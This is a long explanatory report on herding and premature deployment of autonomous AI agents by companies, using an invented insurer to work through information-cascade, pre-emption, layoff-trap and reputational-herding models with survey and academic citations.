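# Herding and the Premature Deployment of Autonomous AI Systems

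## What herding is and when a deployment counts as premature

Herding means choosing an action because others have chosen it. Economists have used it to explain surgical fads, waves of investment and other cases where many people settle on the same choice, sometimes a poor one. It may also help explain why companies let AI systems do work with little human supervision before they have good evidence that the systems do it well.

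Suppose an insurer begins a six-month trial in which its claims calls are handled by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. In the second month, two rivals announce that they already use such agents. At the next board meeting, a director asks why the company has none. In the third month, the chief executive puts the agent on every call, although the trial is only half done.

The insurer is invented, but the pressure on it is familiar to executives. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members for *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026). Of the chief executives, 61% thought their boards were rushing, though some of them may have been too slow themselves. Directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their companies were moving too slowly, and one respondent warned against being "pressured into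 the perception that you're falling behind". Not every director pushes for speed. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 44% put large investment without clear returns among their main worries about AI.

### The terms

An autonomous AI system carries out a task or runs a process with little or no human approval of each step. Customer-service agents, coding agents and driverless cars are examples, though their autonomy largely depends on how a company sets them up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. At higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. The top two levels come closest to the definition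 above. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, describes the approver as someone the agent needs only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. It also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action. So the insurer could let the same agent draft answers for an employee to approve, instead of either giving it full autonomy or not using it.

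Deployment begins when a company relies on a system for real work. A trial may involve real customers, but it is temporary and the company runs it to find out whether the system works. Similarly, the EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, do not count temporary testing in real-world conditions as putting a system into service, provided the test meets the Act's conditions. A "pilot" with no end date and no measure of success is closer to a deployment. A reversal is the withdrawal or reduction of a deployment, including rehiring people for work the company had handed to AI.

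Economists use the word "herding" in several ways, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Their own formal definition of a herd requires only that everyone behaves alike from some point on. By that definition, people who could see all of one another's evidence would form a herd, since they would all eventually arrive at the correct choice. This report uses herding as a causal explanation, meaning that the company would have decided differently, or later, without the example of others.

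### Four reasons to copy

Lieberman and Asaba (2006) sort theories of business imitation into two groups in *Why do firms imitate each other?* Firms may follow others that seem to have better information, or they may imitate to keep level with competitors or limit rivalry. Work on legitimacy and on managers' careers gives two more reasons for imitation.

The insurer cannot see its rivals' trial results, but it can see that they went ahead, and it may infer that the results were good. This inference is reasonable if the rivals ran proper trials and much weaker if they were copying as well. The insurer's own results are a private signal, meaning evidence that others cannot see. In the extreme case, called an information cascade, each newcomer rationally ignores its private signal and follows those before it, which produces a run of identical choices.

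The insurer may also copy its rivals to avoid losing customers to them. If the rivals' AI agents answer immediately at any hour, policyholders may leave a company that keeps them on hold. This reason for copying applies even if the rivals are poorly informed, as long as customers respond to the faster service. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, a survey of 2,500 chief executives by a company that sells AI infrastructure, 65% feared that their business was missing opportunities through lack of investment. That fear is consistent with either reason for copying, but also with a sober assessment of the technology.

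Organisations may also herd to gain legitimacy. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, describes a school of sociology which holds that organisations imitate one another to conform to shared ideas of proper behaviour. Sociologists call this mimetic isomorphism. Because appearances can be enough, a company may announce an agent but leave the actual work largely unchanged, a practice known as symbolic adoption.

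The last reason is that managers are blamed less for a mistake when others have made it too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who ignore substantial private information and copy other managers' investments. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who care about their reputations in the labour market. Half of the chief executives in the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) believed that their job stability depended on integrating AI successfully in 2026. Among the other respondents, more than half thought the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of a weak AI strategy. So managers face a penalty for falling behind, but these answers do not establish that a failed deployment harms a manager less when other companies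 have failed too, which reputational herding also requires.

A company's reason for copying its rivals affects what would make it stop. If it took their deployments as evidence that the agents work, proof that those agents perform badly should stop it. The same proof may have little effect on a chief executive who is copying rivals for fear of losing their job.

### A test of prematurity

A deployment is premature if, given the evidence available at the time, waiting or running a smaller trial had a higher expected value than deploying. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.

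Before its trial began, the insurer could either deploy the agent at once or run the trial first. Suppose it saw a 50% chance that the agent works well enough. A working agent saves $1 million every six months, and the company looks two years ahead. An agent that fails costs $3 million in refunds, lost customers and rehiring before the company removes it. The trial takes six months, costs $0.2 million and reveals for certain whether the agent works. If the agent does not work, the company never deploys it.

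- Deploy now: 0.5 × $4 million − 0.5 × $3 million = $0.5 million.
- Trial first: 0.5 × $3 million − $0.2 million = $1.3 million.

Deploying now has a positive expected value, but it is premature because that value is $0.8 million lower than the value of running the trial first. A board that asks only whether the project should pay for itself will miss this. If the odds are still even halfway through the trial, the case for waiting is stronger, because finishing the trial delays the savings by only three more months.

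Whether to deploy now or run the trial first depends on the probability *p* that the agent works. Deploying now is worth (7*p* − 3) million dollars, and the trial is worth (3*p* − 0.2) million. The two are equal at *p* = 0.7, so above 70% the insurer should deploy at once. If the trial gave the right answer only 80% of the time, its expected value would fall to $0.7 million, which is still slightly better than deploying now.

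The test does not depend on how the deployment turned out. If the chance of success is 50%, the insurer that skips its trial will succeed half the time, but its decision is still premature. If the chance is 90%, the insurer is right to deploy at once, even though it will fail one time in ten. A reversal alone is therefore weak evidence that a deployment was premature. This applies to well-known cases such as Klarna, the payments company that went back to hiring people for customer service.

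Other companies' decisions affect the calculation through *p*. If one rival ran an independent trial of the same kind of agent, with a 70% chance of a correct answer, and deployed because of the result, the insurer should raise its estimate from 50% to 70%. With two such rivals, the estimate should rise to about 84%. Rivals that merely copied others should not change it. Herding and prematurity are therefore separate questions, because a company can be right to follow others and can deploy too early without following anyone. Herding can also cause delay, if companies hold back because others do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, thinks slowness is the real problem in the United States.

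The test is harder to apply in practice for two reasons. First, the sums above count only the company's money. If a failed agent also harms customers in ways the company never pays for, a deployment can be sensible for the company but premature for everyone taken together. Second, evidence is scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. Only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model, and 135 of 240 safety-related entries had no public information. When a developer discloses so little about safety, a buyer's own trial is more valuable.

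### Rival explanations

Herding can explain a wave of deployments, but the simplest alternative is that AI got better. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One strong release can therefore make deployment more likely to succeed for thousands of companies in the same month, even if none of them looks at the others. In Cisco's survey, 60% of chief executives said AI had beaten their expectations in 2025. If better models fully explain the wave, adoption should follow model releases, begin with the tasks that the new models do well, and proceed just as fast in companies that cannot see what their peers are doing. If companies are herding, a company should adopt sooner when more of its peers have adopted, even when all of them have access to the same models, and should sometimes adopt against its own trial results.

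Early investment may also bring gains later. Employees learn to work with the system and the company puts its records in order, which prepares it to make good use of the next model. Deploying now would be the right decision for the insurer if early use taught it something worth more than $0.8 million that a trial would not. This explanation predicts that the same companies will have losses first and gains later, with the largest gains where the company also spent on training and reorganisation. Herding gives no reason to expect the later gains, but it does predict that companies will drop their systems when their peers do.

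Rivalry can produce haste without any imitation. If the first insurer to offer instant claims handling wins customers, each has a reason to hurry before anyone else has moved. An insurer that expected to lose more than $0.8 million of business by waiting would serve its own interests by skipping the trial. The trial might still be better for the industry as a whole, because much of the business one insurer keeps would otherwise go to another. If rivalry alone were at work, companies would hurry even when no competitor had deployed, and would hurry most where customers switch easily. Rivalry may also drive companies towards different uses of AI. Barnett and colleagues contrast the sociology of imitation, which predicts that organisations will grow alike, with ecological theory, which predicts that competition will push them apart. Unlike rivalry, copying for information, legitimacy or protection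 from blame can also occur between companies that share no customers, as when a hospital follows a bank.

Finally, AI may be only the stated reason for ordinary job cuts. A company with weak sales, or one that hired too many people in better years, may prefer to tell investors that software has replaced the workers it laid off. In that case, the timing of the cuts should depend on the company's finances rather than advances in AI, and no working AI system should have replaced the workers. A company that was herding on deployment would be using such a system. A company might do both, because companies may also copy one another's excuses. But if a company that used AI as an excuse later hires again, the hiring is not evidence that an AI system failed.

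### Why simultaneous adoption proves nothing

In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. This figure cannot establish herding, because members of a group may act alike either because they respond to each other or because they face similar circumstances. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), the economist Charles Manski compares the problem to watching a person and a mirror image move almost together. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or both responded to something else.

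The algebra is short. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, sets out a model in which a person's expected behaviour depends partly on the average behaviour of a reference group and partly on the person's own characteristics. Applied to insurers, let *m* be the share that adopts agents, *a* the part of that share due to their own reasons, such as model quality and wage costs, and *b* the strength of imitation. If all insurers have the same reasons of their own, then

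*m* = *bm* + *a*, so that *m* = *a* / (1 − *b*).

Suppose 60% of insurers adopt. With no imitation (*b* = 0), their own reasons account for all 60 points. With *b* = 0.5, those reasons account for 30 points and imitation for the other 30. With *b* = 0.8, they account for 12. All three cases produce the same adoption figure, so a larger sample of insurers would not help distinguish them.

To separate the cases, a researcher needs companies in the same group whose own reasons differ, and needs to know which companies each one watches. Manski shows that a researcher who does not already know people's reference groups cannot work them out from behaviour alone. A bank, for example, might follow other banks or large technology companies. Who copies whom can be informative even when timing is not. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, a study of Japanese soft-drink makers, starts from launches that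 bunch together and product lines that duplicate one another. Some of the rivalry and risk theories it tests predict that firms will mimic others with comparable resources, while other theories explain imitation as a way to save on the cost of information.

Besides records of behaviour, Manski names controlled experiments and people's own explanations of their actions as sources of evidence. An experiment can randomly vary what people see others do, though its setting may differ greatly from a boardroom. Executives can explain their own decisions, but one who copied a rival to avoid blame has good reason to cite the technology's merits instead.

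## Models of learning from others' choices

In the earlier example, seeing two rivals deploy after independent trials raised the insurer's estimate from 50% to about 84%. If the insurer deploys too, the next company sees three deployments and has to decide how much evidence the third adds. Two papers from 1992 worked out the answer, and economists still build on them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrated it with diners choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) applied similar reasoning to surgery, elections and the mating choices of grouse.

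### How a cascade starts

Suppose insurers decide one after another whether to deploy a claims agent. The agent either works for all of them or fails for all of them, and at first both are equally likely. Each insurer sees what earlier insurers decided, but not their trial results, and runs its own trial, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. A right decision gains as much as a wrong one loses, so each insurer deploys if it thinks the agent is more likely to work than to fail. If the evidence is balanced, it follows its own trial.

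The first insurer has only its own trial result and follows it. The second can infer that result from the first insurer's decision. If its own result is the same, it makes the same choice. If the two results conflict, they cancel out, and the second insurer follows its own trial. The first two decisions therefore reveal both results.

Now suppose the first two insurers both deployed. Two favourable results have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the agent works and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it fails, so the chance that it works is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. If the third insurer's own trial goes badly, that cancels one favourable result and lowers the chance to 70%. This is still well above half, so the third insurer deploys whatever its trial shows. A cascade therefore starts once one choice leads by two, because the third insurer's decision adds no evidence and leaves every later insurer in the same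 position.

How often is the cascade wrong? Take the case in which the agent fails, and look at the first two trials:

- With probability 0.49 both are right, and a correct cascade of rejection begins.
- With probability 0.09 both are wrong, and a mistaken cascade of deployment begins.
- With probability 0.42 they disagree, and the next pair of insurers starts afresh.

Pairs that disagree change nothing, so the chance of a wrong cascade is 0.09/0.58, about 16%. If the agent works, the industry has the same chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten insurers is about 1%, and on average the whole industry relies on the results of three or four trials.

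Copying is still sensible for each insurer, because its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time. But copying harms the insurers that come later. If 25 insurers decided without seeing one another's choices, a later insurer that followed the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality". He points out that companies might all agree, before they know their place in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

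A company in a cascade may therefore pass the test of prematurity even when the industry is making a mistake. The danger is that a board will count fifty deployments as fifty successful trials and feel almost certain, when they may provide only two trials' worth of evidence.

If trials cost money, companies in a cascade have little reason to run them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that even a small cost eventually stops people from gathering their own evidence. A cascade among companies would then show up more as skipped trials than as ignored bad results.

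The figure of 16% depends on how companies settle ties. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, they toss a coin, which makes the second company's choice a less reliable guide to its trial. With 70% accuracy, wrong cascades then rise to about 25%. Prior opinion matters too. In Banerjee's example, diners start out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second diner's information cancels the first one's, so the second diner relies on the prior and also chooses A, and all 100 end up eating there.

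### How one report can break a cascade

When people conform because deviance is penalised, or because a product is more useful if others have it, conformity becomes harder to break as more people join. A cascade does not grow stronger as it grows longer, because the later choices contain no information. Suppose 1,000 insurers have deployed an agent in a cascade, and a regulator then publishes an unfavourable test of it that is only as accurate as one private trial. The test cancels one of the two favourable results behind the cascade, and the chance that the agent works drops from 84.5% to 70%. An insurer whose own trial goes badly now faces even odds and follows its trial, so the next insurer's decision again depends on its own evidence.

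The cascade may well resume. Given what the insurers know at that point, the next one has a 58% chance of getting a favourable result and deploying, which would restore the lead of two. Otherwise the lead falls to zero, where it began. If the next three insurers all decline, a cascade of rejection begins, so one report and three trials can be enough to reverse a cascade of 1,000 deployments.

Repeated public reports make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, if trials are right 75% of the time, the thousandth decision-maker would be in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public reports, 86% with an average of one report per thousand decisions, and 98% with an average of ten.

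A public report can do harm if it appears before anyone has decided. Suppose each insurer's own trial is right 70% of the time, and a benchmark that is right 71% of the time is published before the first insurer chooses. Every insurer follows the benchmark because it is slightly more reliable than its own trial, so the industry is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 16% without the benchmark. A prominent company would have the same effect if it went first and its trial were slightly better than everyone else's. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to the senior ones.

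### Seeing results as well as choices

The discussion so far has assumed that companies see one another's decisions but not the results. In Banerjee's model, the results come out only after everyone has chosen. If each deployment instead had an immediate and unmistakable public result, the first failure would end a mistaken cascade. If results took a year to appear, every insurer that deployed during that year would have made the same mistake. Ambiguous results work like the regulator's test, in that each one may lead the next few companies to rely on their own evidence again.

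Seeing results corrects rash deployment better than it corrects excessive caution, because an industry that rejects an agent never finds out how it would have performed. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which everyone sees all past results. One option gains or loses 1, the other gains or loses 2, and early news about the first is good. People may settle on the first option and never try the second, even when the second would have gained twice as much. More accurate reviews of past results can also raise the chance of a wrong cascade, because people stop relying on their own information sooner.

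The benefits of a new technology can appear before its drawbacks. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues retold a study of 84 growers in a New Mexico village who were offered hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None grew it in 1945, 60% did by 1947, and 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Adoption of an AI agent could follow the same course if the savings on wages appear in the first month but dissatisfied customers take a year to leave. Rivals who copied the deployment in the meantime would have seen only the favourable part of its real results.

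### Long inaction and sudden exit

Companies can usually choose when to act, and waiting lets them learn from others. The company with the best evidence has the least to gain from waiting. In one model that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, nobody knows how good anyone else's evidence is, so everyone holds back until the best-informed company moves. The rest then follow at once, so the whole industry adopts based on one company's evidence. In other models, too many companies wait for too long because each hopes another will go first.

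Exit can be just as abrupt. Caplin and Leahy's *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (1994) describes three stages and applies them to investment in an industry. In the first, companies continue with routine business and their private information stays hidden. In the second, the information reaches a threshold and some companies change course. In the third, the others respond to what this reveals.

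A simplified example shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose 100 insurers are using an agent, and each will withdraw it after three bad quarters in a row. A failing agent has a bad quarter 70% of the time and a working one 30% of the time. Nobody withdraws in the first two quarters. After the third, about 34 insurers withdraw if the agent is failing, but only about 3 if it works. The remaining insurers can now tell whether the agent is failing. If 34 have left, the rest should leave too, including those whose own results were good.

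In the example, the insurers together had enough evidence after one quarter, when about 70 of them had seen bad results, but each knew only its own results. Their mass exit is correct but late. The same is true in Caplin and Leahy's model, where companies keep receiving information and eventually make the right choice. A cluster of AI reversals could therefore mean that many of the companies had private doubts for months. It would not establish that they had deployed without evidence, or that those who left were following a fashion.

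### When the facts keep changing

A cascade in the basic model lasts for ever unless new information arrives. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, showed that it ends by itself if the underlying facts can change. In their model there is a fixed chance after each decision that the better choice becomes the worse one. During a cascade no new evidence comes in, and the old evidence becomes less relevant. If *q* is the estimated chance that the agent works and *e* is the chance of a change, the estimate for the next company is

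(1 − *e*)*q* + *e*(1 − *q*).

Repeating this step moves the estimate towards 50%. Once it has fallen to 70%, an insurer whose trial goes badly will act on that result, and the industry will start learning again.

If trials are right 70% of the time and the facts have a 1% chance of changing per decision, a cascade can last at most 26 decisions, according to a formula that Moscarini and colleagues derive. The limit falls to 5 decisions when the chance of change is 5%, and no cascade can start when it is 21% or more. For small chances of change, the limit is about a quarter of the average interval between changes, so a cascade could last about three months if companies decided at a steady pace and the facts changed once a year on average.

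This does not necessarily mean that AI cascades will be short, even though AI changes quickly, because the model assumes that change is as likely to make a working agent fail as to make a failing one work. New AI models are usually better than old ones. If the technology only improved, companies' estimate of the chance that agents work would rise towards certainty, which would eventually end a cascade of rejection but not a cascade of deployment. Moscarini and colleagues state that, in general, a cascade is sure to end only if the estimate is moving towards a level at which companies would use their own evidence. A cascade of deployment is more likely to meet this condition if agents can also get worse, for instance because fraudsters learn to deceive them.

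When people are unsure whether the right choice has changed, their behaviour can also change more often than the right choice does. In a 1992 example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, private signals were 90% accurate and there was a 5% chance that the right choice would change after 100 decisions. The crowd had a more than 9.35% chance of switching, because the possibility of a change was enough to make people consult their own signals again. *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022) implies that even a tiny chance of change greatly limits what people can learn by watching others, since some people must keep acting on fresh evidence.

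### Many companies, one AI forecast

In all these models, each decision-maker has separate evidence. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, asked what happens when some of them consult the same AI forecast instead. Wang's example is financial analysts recommending a stock, but insurers can take their place. Some insurers run their own 70% trials. Others ask an AI system whether claims agents work, and all get the same answer. Observers see each decision but cannot tell which kind of insurer made it.

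A shared forecast makes runs of identical decisions among insurers more likely, but it also makes a run less persuasive to a rational observer. The observer knows that ten deployments may repeat one forecast, and so may rely on private evidence for longer. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the forecast is and how many insurers use it.

If the forecast is less accurate than a trial, its users soon abandon it to follow the crowd, and others never learn what the forecast was. Wrong cascades become more likely than in the 1992 model if more than half of the insurers use the forecast. When only a few do, the result depends on how insurers settle ties. Wrong cascades become less likely if insurers toss a coin, because those without the forecast keep using their own trials for longer, but more likely if insurers go by their own evidence.

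A forecast that is more accurate than a trial eventually becomes known. Suppose the first insurer deploys, several others follow, and then one declines. Only an unfavourable forecast would lead it to decline, so everyone now knows what the forecast was. They also know that the first insurer did not use the forecast and must have had a favourable trial. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, the forecast and that trial together imply a 63% chance that the agent fails. An insurer with a favourable trial of its own would still deploy, so further trials can correct a mistaken forecast. If the forecast is right 86% of the time, the chance of failure is 72%, which is too high for one more favourable trial to justify deploying. Insurers then stop using their trials, so if the forecast is wrong, the whole industry follows it.

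A more accurate forecast can thus raise the chance of a wrong cascade. This happens at an accuracy of 84.5%, where the forecast is worth exactly two agreeing trials. In Wang's calculation, where a tenth of decision-makers use the forecast, passing that level raises the chance of a wrong cascade by 3.8 percentage points, from about 12% to 15.5%. That is no better than having no forecast and letting insurers settle ties by their own trials. The forecast's accuracy has to improve by another 3.8 points to bring the chance back down to about 12%. Above 84.5%, the industry is wrong exactly as often as the forecast is, however many insurers run good trials of their own.

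The mechanism requires only a common source that people cannot identify from outside, so a consultant's report or a popular benchmark could have the same effect as a chatbot. Trials can also share a source. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on three families of models, so two insurers testing different products may both miss the same flaw. Wang's model goes further and assumes that all users' forecasts are identical. Wang leaves partial agreement between forecasts, and the decision whether to consult one, to future work.

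### Copying companies that do well

Executives may pay more attention to what successful companies do than to how many companies have adopted a technology. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) compares these two kinds of imitation in an agent-based model, a simulation of many separate decision-makers following simple rules. Each of its 1,000 companies can observe a few others. In one version, a company adopts a digital technology when enough of the companies it observes have adopted it. In another, it considers only companies worth more than itself.

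A "cascade" here is a rapid rise in adoption to at least half of all companies. Unlike in Banerjee's model, no company has a private signal to ignore. Cascades occurred in 99% of runs when companies copied successful ones, but never when they copied the crowd. In those runs, adoption stayed at about 1%, roughly where it had started.

The result depends heavily on the starting conditions. On average, companies needed to see about 70% of the relevant peers adopt before they would follow. When only 1% have adopted, a company almost never sees enough adopters to follow. But the successful peers soon consist largely of adopters, because Almirall and colleagues set the average return at 150% per period with the technology and 15% without it. After five periods at those rates, an adopter is worth 98 times its initial value and a non-adopter twice. Cascades disappeared when the average return with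 the technology was only one and a half to two times the return without it.

The simulation therefore describes the spread of a technology that really is much better, so it gives little support to the idea that copying winners would spread a poor one. It gives better evidence about which companies need to be copied for a technology to spread. In one setting, adoption rose rapidly in 86% of runs when the first adopters were the best-connected companies, 47% when they were scattered at random, and 16% when they were clustered together. If AI spreads this way, a few widely watched companies could matter more than the total number of adopters.

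Actual companies can also misjudge why another company succeeded. In the simulation, the technology causes the success, but an actual company may deploy AI because it is rich enough to afford it, and an observer who credits the AI with its profits would be mistaken.

### How well the assumptions fit AI deployment

Bikhchandani and colleagues expected their model to apply when people decide in sequence, combine private information with what they see others do, learn more from actions than from talk, and face no penalties or spillovers that would make them conform anyway.

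AI deployment fits the first two conditions fairly well. Companies adopt at different times, and many run trials and keep the results private. But other companies usually see an announcement rather than the deployment itself. If the adoption is only symbolic, rivals may be copying a deployment that never took place. The model does not cover this case, because it assumes that every visible choice is real.

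Companies also have more options than the model's yes or no. A company can give an agent 5% of its calls, or have it draft answers for an employee to approve, and the scale it chooses shows how confident it is. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that adding options can make cascades much less harmful, though not always. With signals that are correct 70% of the time, going from three options to five cut their measure of the average error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Companies lose this benefit if they learn only that a rival "uses AI agents", and not at what scale.

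The agent may also work better for some companies than for others. A claims agent may suit an insurer with simple policies and tidy records but fail at another insurer. When companies know about such differences, they learn less from others' choices, so cascades should start later or not at all. When they do not know, a company may follow others into a deployment that suits them but not it.

Companies also talk to one another, through consultants, conferences and employees who change jobs, but this does not always prevent wrong cascades. In one of the survey's examples, everyone sees the private signal of the person just before them, and wrong cascades still occur and last for ever. People in the model must also work out which earlier choices were informative, and laboratory experiments have tested whether they do.

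The last condition is the least realistic because insurers compete for the same customers, so a rival's deployment can change what an agent is worth to a company as well as what the company believes about it. Managers may also copy rivals to protect their reputations, and the model leaves out reputational penalties.

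## Models of rivalry, blame and cutting safety

Companies in a cascade may deploy an agent because they are wrong about how well it works. Companies can also deploy too early when they all know exactly what the agent is worth, because one company's deployment may reduce its rivals' profits and shareholders may judge a manager by what other managers did.

### Racing to be first

Suppose two insurers each make a profit of $10 million a year. If one deploys a claims agent, its profit rises to $18 million a year while it is the only one with an agent, and the other's falls to $8 million. Once both have agents, each makes $12 million a year. Deploying an agent, including making it reliable, costs $80 million at first, and this cost halves every year. The example ignores interest for simplicity.

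If the insurers had to commit to their dates in advance, the first would deploy after about 2.8 years. By then the cost would be $11.5 million and falling by $8 million a year, the same amount the first insurer gains from each year of deployment. The second insurer gains only $4 million a year, so it would wait another year. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes an early model by Jennifer Reinganum with this result, in which the leader ends up richer than the follower.

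Without a commitment, the follower would rather deploy a day before the leader, and the leader a day before that. The first deployment date gets earlier until leading is no better than following. In the example, that date is about 1.5 years in, when deployment costs $29 million. The intended leader is about $7 million worse off than under the commitment, and the follower nearly $3 million.

This is pre-emption, which Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analysed for two firms in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. They also found that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can instead wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them best. In the example, if a sole adopter earned $16 million a year instead of $18 million, both insurers could hold off for about 4.8 years.

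Deploying after 1.5 years makes sense for each insurer individually, because waiting would give its rival the lead, and is premature only when the two insurers are considered together.

Pre-emption requires a lead that lasts. The first insurer in the example has the market to itself for over two years, but if a company buys its agent from a vendor, its rival may buy the same one a month later. The chance to learn from others also favours waiting, and Hoppe's survey is mainly about why adoption usually starts late. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no large US producer used it until 1964.

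### When layoffs shrink the market

A company that replaces workers with AI may leave its rivals with fewer customers, because those workers have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one industry of identical firms that each decide once, at the same time, how much work to automate. The firms can all foresee the consequences.

Let *s* be the saving from automating one task and *ℓ* the sales that the industry loses as a result. If workers earn a wage *w*, recover a share *η* of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products, then

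*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

A firm that automates keeps all of *s* but, with *N* firms sharing the market equally, loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales. It therefore automates if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, although the firms as a group gain only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*.

Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $60. Workers spend 70% of their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 20% of their lost income. Automating a task then saves $40 but reduces the industry's sales by $56. If ten firms share those sales equally, a firm that automates one task loses only $5.60 of its own sales. But if all ten automate a task, each saves $40 and loses $56 in sales. Each firm therefore gains by automating whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

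This result assumes that every task is equally easy to automate. If some tasks are harder, firms automate only part of their work, but still more than is best for them as a group. The excess grows with the number of competitors and is zero for a monopolist. Better AI can make the excess larger, because each firm hopes to take market share by producing more, but those gains cancel out when all firms do the same.

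The effect on a single industry is probably much smaller than in the example. A claims handler might spend 2% of their income on insurance rather than 70%. The lost sales would then be $1.60 per task, and insurers as a group would gain from automation unless AI cost more than $98.40 per task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one sector understates the problem, since layoffs reduce spending everywhere. That is a reason to worry about the whole economy, but it also means most of the harm falls on companies outside the industry. Cheap AI also weakens the starkest version of the trap. Lost spending cannot exceed the lost wage, so if AI is nearly free and every task is easy to automate, firms as a group lose nothing by automating everything.

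Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the evidence to look for is falling profits during mass layoffs. They acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to cause this.

Each firm in this model would automate even if no other firm did, so the firms are not herding. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) shows how the same loss of spending can make one firm's choice depend on the others'. The firms in that paper are local service businesses, such as law practices and design studios, that already use AI. Each chooses whether to keep a team of specialists to work with the AI. A team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But the team's wages are a fixed cost, which is easier to cover when sales are high.

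Let *M* be a firm's sales and *κ* the extra share of sales that it keeps if it has a team. The firm keeps its team if *κM* exceeds the payroll it would save by automating. If this condition is true when all the other firms keep their teams but false when they all automate, then it is stable for every firm to keep its team and also stable for every firm to automate.

Suppose a team costs 40 and its members spend half their wages at local firms. Customers from outside the region spend 80 at each firm, so sales per firm are 100 if all firms keep their teams and 80 if none do. A firm keeps 85% of its sales with a team and 40% without one. Its profits are:

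| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its team | 45 | 28 |
| Firm automates | 40 | 32 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do, but all earn more if they all keep their teams than if they all automate. Banerjee and Wang also let firms reorganise at different times. For a range of starting points, firms automate if they expect the market to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow, and either expectation proves correct.

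A firm in this position does not need to watch its competitors, because falling sales are enough to make it automate. A small improvement in AI could also turn this situation, which has two stable outcomes, into one like the layoff trap. If an automated firm kept 46% of its sales, automating would be more profitable even when the others kept their teams. All firms would then automate and earn 36.8 each, less than the 45 they earned before.

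### Sharing the blame

In Scharfstein and Stein's model of copying to protect one's reputation, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either "smart", with useful private evidence, or "dumb", with evidence that is only noise, and neither knows their own type. Employers later see both choices and the result, and use them to judge how likely each manager is to be smart.

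The crucial assumption is that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Lecture notes by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, explain that smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth". Two managers who are wrong together may therefore both have been smart and unlucky, while a manager who is wrong alone was probably dumb.

Suppose half of managers are smart and all smart managers have the same evidence about an AI agent, which is right 90% of the time. Dumb managers' evidence is a coin toss. The agent is equally likely to work or fail at the outset. If the market assumes that both managers followed their evidence, it will estimate the chance that the second one is smart as follows:

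| | Second manager was right | Second manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same choice as the first | 66% | 33% |
| Made a different choice | 60% | 7% |

If the first manager deploys but the second has unfavourable evidence, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the agent is as likely to work as to fail. The second manager can expect an average rating of about 50% by deploying and 33% by declining, and therefore deploys. The market anticipates this, so it learns nothing from the decision.

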